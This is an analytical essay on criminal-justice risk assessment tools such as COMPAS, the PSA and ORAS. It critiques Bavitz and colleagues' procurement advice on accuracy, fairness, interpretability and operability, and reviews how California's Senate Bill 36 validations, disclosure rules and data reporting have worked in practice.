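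The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, and Bavitz and colleagues put widely used tools between 0.65 and 0.75. If each of 100 defendants who reoffended is paired with each of 100 who did not, there are 10,000 pairs. With an AUC of 0.70, the reoffender has the higher score in about 7,000 of them, counting each tie as half.

But the AUC compares pairs of defendants, and doesn't tell a judge how likely the one defendant in court is to reoffend. Suppose a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else, which gives an AUC of 0.70.

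| | Half of defendants reoffend | One in ten reoffends |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 70 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 270 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 21% |

COMPAS shows the same effect. ProPublica found that the tool's violence score ranked defendants slightly better than its general score, by a measure closely related to the AUC (65.1% of pairs ranked correctly, against 63.6%). But because violent crime is much rarer, only 20% of the people flagged for violence went on to commit a violent crime, while 61% of those flagged for reoffending in general did reoffend.

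Bavitz and colleagues misinterpret that 61% when they write that COMPAS was only marginally more accurate than a coin toss among people it had classed as higher risk, which they call "simply not good enough". Flagging people by coin toss would have produced a group in which 45% reoffended, the same rate as among all defendants, rather than the 50% their comparison implies. ProPublica's table of results leaves out the 45% figure, but Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime* adds it when it replicates the table. The rate among people COMPAS flagged was 16 points higher than that, and about twice the 31% rate among those it rated low risk.

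The corrected data in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* make the problem with the coin comparison clearer. Among the people COMPAS flagged, 52% reoffended, which is close to 50% but 16 points above the overall rate of 36%.

This doesn't make COMPAS a good tool. In the corrected data, its label was right for 66% of defendants, while a rule that called everyone low risk would have been right for 64%. The percentage of correct labels is also a poor test, because such a rule would miss every reoffender. Bavitz and his coauthors propose a better standard, which is that a tool should predict at least as well as methods that don't use an algorithm, such as structured expert judgment. The coin-toss comparison is weaker evidence against COMPAS than a 2018 study they cite, in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice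 expertise.

### Fairness

Because no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness, Bavitz and colleagues want officials to choose a definition openly. They ask whether a state should keep a new tool if it leaves racial bias unchanged but courts deny bail to fewer people overall. They don't answer, but they want the public to debate it.

Bavitz and his coauthors also want developers to explain why any input that closely tracks race is necessary. To check this, a government could ask the developer to rerun the tool without the input and report how much accuracy it loses and how much the racial gap narrows.

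Leaving out race and a few obvious proxy variables won't be enough. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (2019) explains why with an example from car insurance. People who often drive to parties have more accidents and drive more at night. Even with perfectly accurate data, an insurer that knows only when people drive will charge more for night driving, and so overcharge people who work night shifts.

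Leaving a trait out of a tool is sometimes unfair. ProPublica found that 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use. In Wisconsin, Loomis complained that COMPAS did take gender into account. Bavitz and colleagues discuss fairness almost entirely in terms of race, so a government that followed their questions closely could overlook whether a tool should consider gender.

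### Interpretability

Defendants need to know their score and what produced it, for three reasons. An input may be wrong because of an inaccurate police record or a misheard answer. The tool may be unreliable, though few defendants can afford to show that. Or the tool may be wrong about a particular defendant, as when it counts past drug use against someone who has since recovered. A defendant needs the recorded answers to correct an input, and the formula and validation studies to challenge the whole tool.

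Judges need to know what the score predicts. Bavitz and colleagues note that a five-year prediction is of limited use in a bail hearing, where the court is concerned with the period before trial. According to ProPublica, Northpointe designed COMPAS's general score to predict new offenses over two years, so it has a milder form of this problem. Judges should also know whether the score includes problems that treatment could reduce. Otherwise they may treat a need for help as a fixed sign of danger.

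The advice to translate scores into plain words is risky unless judges also see the percentage risk that each label represents. Many people would assume that the top level of a five-point scale means a risk of 80% to 100%. But the Partnership on AI cites a study of one pretrial tool in which only 35% of people at the top level missed court or were rearrested before trial.

Bavitz and colleagues worry that judges will trust a computer's number too much, but they also want judges to trust it enough to overcome their own prejudices. Training has to address both concerns, and they suggest basic education in statistics, which judges in Wisconsin had asked for. Kentucky's experience suggests that distrust or habit may be a bigger problem than too much trust.

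### Operability

Even a good tool is of little use if staff can't run it properly. Some tools ask hundreds of questions, and any of them can introduce an error. Small changes in wording may change the answer, as with "are you using drugs at the moment?" and "do you use drugs?" Some defendants will need a translation. If the inputs come from several agencies, some will be missing, and the tool may still produce a score. Bavitz and colleagues therefore prefer tools that need few sources of information, and tell buyers to budget for staff and support as well as the license.

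California's prisons had most of these problems, and a validation study would not have revealed them. The California State Auditor reported that staff read 93 COMPAS questions aloud to incoming men and 188 to incoming women, and mostly couldn't verify the answers. The software identified up to five kinds of need, but the prisons had programs for only two. The department also couldn't document $14.6 million in COMPAS costs that it had reported to the legislature.

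### Openness, and aims that conflict

Bavitz and colleagues argue that governments can't answer any of the four questions without transparency. That transparency has to cover the agencies that use the tool and the data they produce, as well as the tool itself. They add that even a completely open process can end in an unjust result. Critics of Pennsylvania's instrument could see what went into it and still objected to it.

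Bavitz and his coauthors go too far when they say that nobody can test variables for bias unless the algorithm is public. ProPublica measured COMPAS's error rates without the formula, using scores released by Broward County and open court records. The formula matters more in individual cases, because a defendant who suspects that a mistaken arrest record raised the score has to be able to recalculate it. So a state should demand both the formula and the results.

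The four aims can also conflict. A complex tool that draws on many changing facts about a person may predict better than a short checklist, but it is harder to explain and to run. Karp's findings suggest that this conflict is sometimes smaller than it looks, since dropping weak questions can make a tool both simpler and more accurate. Where a conflict remains, Bavitz and colleagues leave the balance to "procurers", which is the weakest point in their advice. Procurers are the generalists whose lack of expertise prompted the report, and balancing accuracy against fairness is a moral decision of the kind Bavitz and colleagues wanted to put before the public.

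### What the questions leave out

The biggest omission from the four questions is where to set the cutoff between risk levels. In ProPublica's data, counting "medium" and "high" scores as risky flags 46% of defendants, while counting only "high" scores flags 19%. The choice of cutoff could affect the jail population more than the choice between two tools.

The report also lacks a sample contract. Bavitz and colleagues say that contracts should be flexible and open to review, but a generalist buyer needs specific wording. At a minimum, the contract should give the state the formula and the right to test it, let defense lawyers recalculate a score, allow changes without a new purchase, and let the state keep its records if it ends the contract. The report's questions also don't cover when to reject every tool on offer. They include a passing standard only for accuracy, which is a comparison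 with non-algorithmic methods.

Four months later, the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, filled some of these gaps with ten minimum requirements. California's Senate Bill 10 had prompted the work.

| | Bavitz and colleagues | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secret formulas | Use purchasing power to demand openness | Never deploy a tool that relies on trade secrets |
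| Different risks | Judges should know which one the score predicts | The tool must give a separate score for each |
| Uncertainty | Tell everyone how accurate the tool is | Show a margin of error with each prediction |
| Cutoffs | No advice | Policymakers set them and revisit them |
| Contesting a score | Defendants should know the score and its causes | Keep a permanent record so that others can reproduce the score |
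| After adoption | Keep testing, with outside help | Publish regular audits overseen by an independent body |
| Rejecting every tool | No rule | Meet the requirements before further use |

Bavitz and colleagues mostly compare a tool with other tools or with human judgment. The Partnership on AI's experts preferred to compare it with other reforms that might achieve the same goal. For example, if people miss court because they have no transport, giving them a ride may do more good than predicting more accurately who will miss court.

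The Partnership on AI's requirements are stricter, but one of them may be impossible to meet. The data must measure what the tool claims to predict. For public safety, that means crimes committed, not arrests, and nobody has a complete record of who committed crimes. The Partnership suggested correcting arrest data with surveys of victims and offenders, but it knew of no tool that did so, and some of its experts doubted that anyone could collect good enough data. It believed no existing tool would meet proper standards on all ten points.

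In practice that amounts to advice against using current tools to detain people, although the coalition thought it might be reasonable to use them to release more people automatically. This distinction is more useful than a general yes or no, because a mistaken release and a mistaken detention harm different people. Many coalition members also worried that governments would respond by writing standards that were easy to meet.

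## Have governments followed this advice, and has it helped?

California has come closest to following the advice. Its voters kept money bail in 2020, but counties continued to score defendants and now do so under Senate Bill 36, which the California Legislature passed in 2019. The law requires much of what Bavitz and colleagues recommended, including local testing and public scoring rules. There is no sign that their report prompted the law. *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), by the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, lists the speakers a judicial workgroup heard on the tools in 2019 and 2020. The list includes Stevenson and representatives of Human Rights Watch and the Partnership on AI, but none of the five Berkman Klein authors.

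### What Senate Bill 36 requires

California law requires a county agency that scores defendants before trial to validate its tool at least once every three years. The law defines this as measuring how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new crimes, and whether it has any "disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must use its own most recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar county in the state. The first deadline was 1 July 2021, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page.

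The agency must also publish every item in the tool, the weight of each, and the validation studies, and it may not choose a tool unless it can publish all of these. This rule suits a generalist buyer better than the report's advice to bargain for openness, because the buyer needs no negotiating skill to rule out vendors that insist on secrecy.

The Judicial Council must report every year how accurate each tool is by race, gender and offense, and how often judges depart from the tool's recommendations.

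The law leaves out several things that Bavitz and colleagues or the Partnership on AI wanted. It sets no passing standard for accuracy or fairness and doesn't define bias, so whoever runs the study picks the measure. It doesn't require an outside tester or give defendants a right to see how an agency calculated their score. It applies only before trial, so it would not have covered the prison system's COMPAS contract.

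Idaho passed a shorter law in 2019 that fills one of these gaps. It lets the public inspect and test the data and records behind a pretrial tool, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and bars developers from claiming trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for evidence. But unlike California's law, it sets no timetable for validation, so the two laws together come closer to the report's advice than either does alone.

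### What the validation studies found

The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) reports the first statewide results. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the University of Cincinnati's ORAS, and two versions of a Virginia tool, the VPRAI and VPRAI-R. None uses race or gender as an input. Their AUCs were "good" or "excellent" for nearly every outcome.

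Those labels are generous. They follow a scale common in criminology, which appears in Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh's 2013 review of 19 tools. On that scale, an AUC of 0.64 is good and 0.71 is excellent, so COMPAS, at about 0.70 in Florida, would also have been rated good.

The study could also use only 23,353 of the 134,253 bookings that counties had assessed, or 17%. It had to leave out people whose cases were still open and people who stayed in jail, since nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have missed court. If judges jail the most worrying high scorers for reasons that the tool doesn't capture, the high scorers left in the study would be safer than high scorers in general, and the tool would look less accurate than it is. A study of released people can't measure how large this effect is.

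By 2022 eight counties had enough data for the Judicial Council to run separate tests by race. For each of five or six outcomes, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction, the Council checked whether people with the same score had the same risk regardless of race or ethnicity. Northpointe preferred this test of fairness for COMPAS.

| County | Tool | Bookings studied | Black defendants' bookings | Outcomes with a significant racial or ethnic difference |
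|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | PSA | 24,972 | 5,670 | 5 of 5 |
| Sacramento | PSA | 10,476 | 3,839 | 5 of 5 |
| San Joaquin | VPRAI | 4,816 | 1,089 | 4 of 6 |
| Alameda | VPRAI-R | 2,439 | 1,017 | 4 of 6 |
| San Mateo | VPRAI-R | 1,372 | 270 | 3 of 6 |
| Ventura | ORAS | 2,440 | Not analyzed | 1 of 6 |
| Sonoma | PSA | 1,546 | Not analyzed | 1 of 5 |
| Tulare | PSA | 1,146 | Not analyzed | 0 of 5 |

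The absence of differences in Tulare means little, because the county had too few black defendants to analyze, so the comparison was between white and Hispanic defendants. In all five counties with enough black defendants to include, at least half of the outcomes showed a difference.

The Judicial Council of California reports that black people and women often had a lower actual risk than others with the same score. In Broward County, black defendants reoffended about as often as white defendants with the same COMPAS rating, or slightly more often. On this one test, California's open tools seem to have done worse than COMPAS, which is secret, although the populations and outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison.

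It is harder to say how much worse. With nearly 25,000 bookings, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, the complaint Flores and colleagues made about ProPublica. The council gives one example of a gap's size, for gender. At a score of 5, a woman had about a 19% chance of a new conviction and a man about 24%. If a court wanted to release everyone whose risk was below 20%, the woman would qualify and the man would not, but a judge who saw only the score would have to treat them alike.

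A developer could fix this by including gender in the formula, as COMPAS did in Loomis's case. The council notes that including race or gender often makes predictions more accurate for every group but may be unconstitutional.

Senate Bill 36 doesn't tell a county what to do after a bad result. The council found that this often left counties to either keep a tool that might not meet their goals or drop it and perhaps return to something worse. They couldn't safely adjust the weights themselves, because amateur changes can invalidate a tool, so the council asked for money to hire researchers who could adjust them properly. Bavitz and colleagues' four questions don't cover what to do after a bad result either.

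Testing has spread beyond the counties in California's pilot program. Yolo County, which was not in the pilot, hired an outside firm, RDA Consulting, to produce the *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024). New Mexico's court administration commissioned *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025), a statewide study of the PSA by Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg. Both studies are closer to the independent testing that Bavitz and colleagues had in mind than a study by California's Judicial Council, which oversees the program that uses the tools, although it did not develop them.

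### Overrides and missing data

The annual figures are less complete than the legislature intended. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), published that December, covers only 17 of the state's 58 counties. Only these counties, which had joined the pilot program that the legislature funded with $75 million in 2019, had the systems to supply records of individual cases. Four of them (Kings, Modoc, Sierra and Tulare) later stopped sending these records, and Los Angeles paused in January 2023 while it upgraded its computers.

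Some of the gaps affect questions the legislature had asked. It wanted results by home ZIP code, which might have shown whether people from poorer neighborhoods fared worse, but about 66% of cases had no ZIP code and the council left the breakdown out. The council had 17 usable records for the version of the Virginia tool that Kings County used.

The report compares recommendations with judges' decisions for 180,693 assessments in 12 counties. It has no recommendations to compare for the other five counties, and some agencies give judges only the score. Even when there is a recommendation, a judge may never act on it because the defendant has already posted bail or prosecutors have dropped the charges.

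A more basic problem is that Senate Bill 36 requires data on how often judges override each tool, but not a breakdown by race. In Kentucky, racial gaps widened because judges responded differently to the same advice. A California county could comply fully with the law and not notice the same thing happening. Breaking down the override figures by race would be easy, since the council already collects data on both.

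### Which tools the counties use now

All 58 of California's superior courts now use a risk assessment tool before trial, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Thirty-seven counties use the PSA or are moving to it, ten use ORAS and ten use a version of the VPRAI. San Diego uses a revised version of the California Pretrial Assessment. No county lists COMPAS, which was in use in 2017.

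The disclosure rule is the obvious explanation, since Northpointe keeps its calculations secret, but it may not be the only one. The legislature also intended its pilot money to spread tools with public factors and weights. Counties that picked the PSA say they chose it because it uses records available at booking, requires no interview and saves staff time. In the report's terms, these reasons concern operability rather than accuracy or fairness. Using existing records also has a drawback, because a tool that does so relies on static factors, which critics in Pennsylvania objected to.

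Counties change tools more often than a three-year testing cycle allows for. Alameda, Nevada and Sierra counties switched to the PSA in 2022, and by April 2026 Kings, San Joaquin and Ventura had switched or were switching too. So three of the eight validations in the table above are of a tool that the county has dropped or is dropping. Testing a new tool requires local data on that tool, which takes years to collect because cases have to finish first.

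### Has any of this helped defendants?

California's figures don't show whether the advice has helped. The pilot program began just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and in April 2020 the courts set bail at $0 for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies. Many people then went home without the assessment they would otherwise have received. The counties also lacked the data to measure bias under the old system. The Judicial Council of California therefore concluded that nobody could tell whether the tools had increased or reduced bias overall. The Kentucky studies are better evidence of what happens when judges receive a score, and they found that the effect depended on the judges.

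Newer figures do show how widely the tools are used. Between July 2024 and June 2025, counties other than Los Angeles reported these releases of people awaiting trial or another outcome.

| How people left jail | Within two days | After two days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jail cited and released them | 128,231 | 3,841 | 132,072 |
| They posted bail | 70,038 | 12,351 | 82,389 |
| A judge accepted a promise to return | 20,408 | 23,848 | 44,256 |
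| A judge ordered monitoring | 8,819 | 13,687 | 22,506 |

Judges review risk reports for the last two groups, which make up 24% of the releases. Bail accounts for 29%, so seven years after the report came out, more Californians left jail by posting bail than were released by a judge who had read a risk report. A risk report may also persuade a judge to lower someone's bail, so the tools could influence somewhat more than 24% of releases.

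Two counties track what happens to the people they monitor. In Solano County, 12% to 19% missed court each quarter and 2% to 3% committed a new offense. In Yolo County, 1% to 3% committed a new offense and fewer than 1% a violent one. Without a comparison group, these rates can't show that the tools or the monitoring worked.

They do show how rare violence is, which limits the PSA as it limited COMPAS. The PSA separately flags defendants for violence if they score at least four of seven possible points on five questions. If 1% of defendants would commit a violent crime when released, and the flag caught 70% of them but also wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, a court that jailed everyone it flagged would hold 304 of every 1,000 defendants to prevent seven of them from committing violent crimes.

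Some of the money has gone to measures that require no prediction. Fifty-three counties now send court date reminders, and 24 courts offer rideshare vouchers, gas cards or bus passes. The Partnership on AI wanted governments to compare the tools with alternatives like these, but the Judicial Council of California gives no figures that would allow the comparison.

The program's funding also fell from $70 million in 2024–25 to about $64 million the next year, and the council expected about $49 million for 2026–27. Courts anticipating the cuts have reported plans to limit the early reviews that let judges release people before their first hearing. Only 33 of the 58 courts submitted all the required data. Since Senate Bill 36 makes much of its annual reporting conditional on adequate funding, the public may get less evidence about the tools while courts keep using them.

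### Should courts use the tools at all?

Bavitz and colleagues left this question open, but others took a position. The 2018 civil-rights coalition of more than 100 groups opposed the tools. It asked that, where courts used them anyway, the tools never recommend detention and anyone not recommended for release get a proper hearing. Human Rights Watch opposed the tools in California. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk assessment for years, withdrew its support in 2020 because it had come to believe that the tools relied on racially unequal data.

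Some critics also commented on the court rules that California's Judicial Council drafted for the tools under Senate Bill 10. In *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, written for the advocacy group Upturn and several others, including AI Now, Koepke argued that two of the draft rules needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible and to protect civil rights.

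The Judicial Council defends the tools by noting that California's constitution already tells judges to consider a defendant's criminal record and likelihood of returning to court. If policing has distorted the record, a judge without the tool still sees the same distorted record. The council adds that, according to existing research, tools can predict better than unaided judges. This defense is a good reply to anyone who assumes that judges without a tool would be unbiased, but it is less convincing against critics who want to detain far fewer people on the basis of predicted risk, whether a judge or a tool makes the prediction.

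The council also argues that abandoning the tools would make bias harder to detect. To find out whether judges treat black and white defendants differently, a researcher has to compare defendants who pose a similar risk, and that requires some kind of score. This may be the best argument for calculating scores, but it doesn't justify showing them to judges, since the council acknowledges that the method works whether or not the judge uses the score.

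The council's report also contains some of the best evidence for the critics. California police arrested black people at a rate of 7,104 per 100,000, compared with 2,534 for white people, and the racial imbalance was larger at arrest than at any other stage of the pretrial process. About half of the bookings in the pilot counties were for vehicle or drug offenses, where police have a lot of discretion. The council cites a 2020 national study by Pierson and colleagues, which found that police stopped fewer black drivers after dark, when officers can't easily see a driver's race. California's studies test the tools against convictions as well as arrests, but this helps only a little because every conviction begins with an arrest.

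One compromise is to use the tools for fewer people. Picard and colleagues found in 2019 that relying only on a tool they had built would produce a racial disparity. The disparity disappeared when they assumed that courts released everyone with a less serious charge and considered risk only for the rest. Kentucky's automatic releases are similar, except that they still depend on the score. A rule based on the charge is easier to explain to a defendant and leaves judges less room to depart from it, but it would carry over any bias in how police choose charges. In the pilot counties, 47% of black people's bookings were for felonies, compared with 36% of white people's.

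### Finding out what a court uses

Officials and defendants outside California often have no statewide list like the Judicial Council's, so researchers and campaigners have tried to fill the gap. The Berkman Klein Center put a database of tools online, Stanford published factsheets on individual tools, and two advocacy groups, the Media Mobilizing Project and MediaJustice, built Mapping Pretrial Injustice, which records where courts use the tools. Such lists need constant upkeep. Of the 17 counties in the Judicial Council's December 2024 list, three were listed with a different tool by April 2026.
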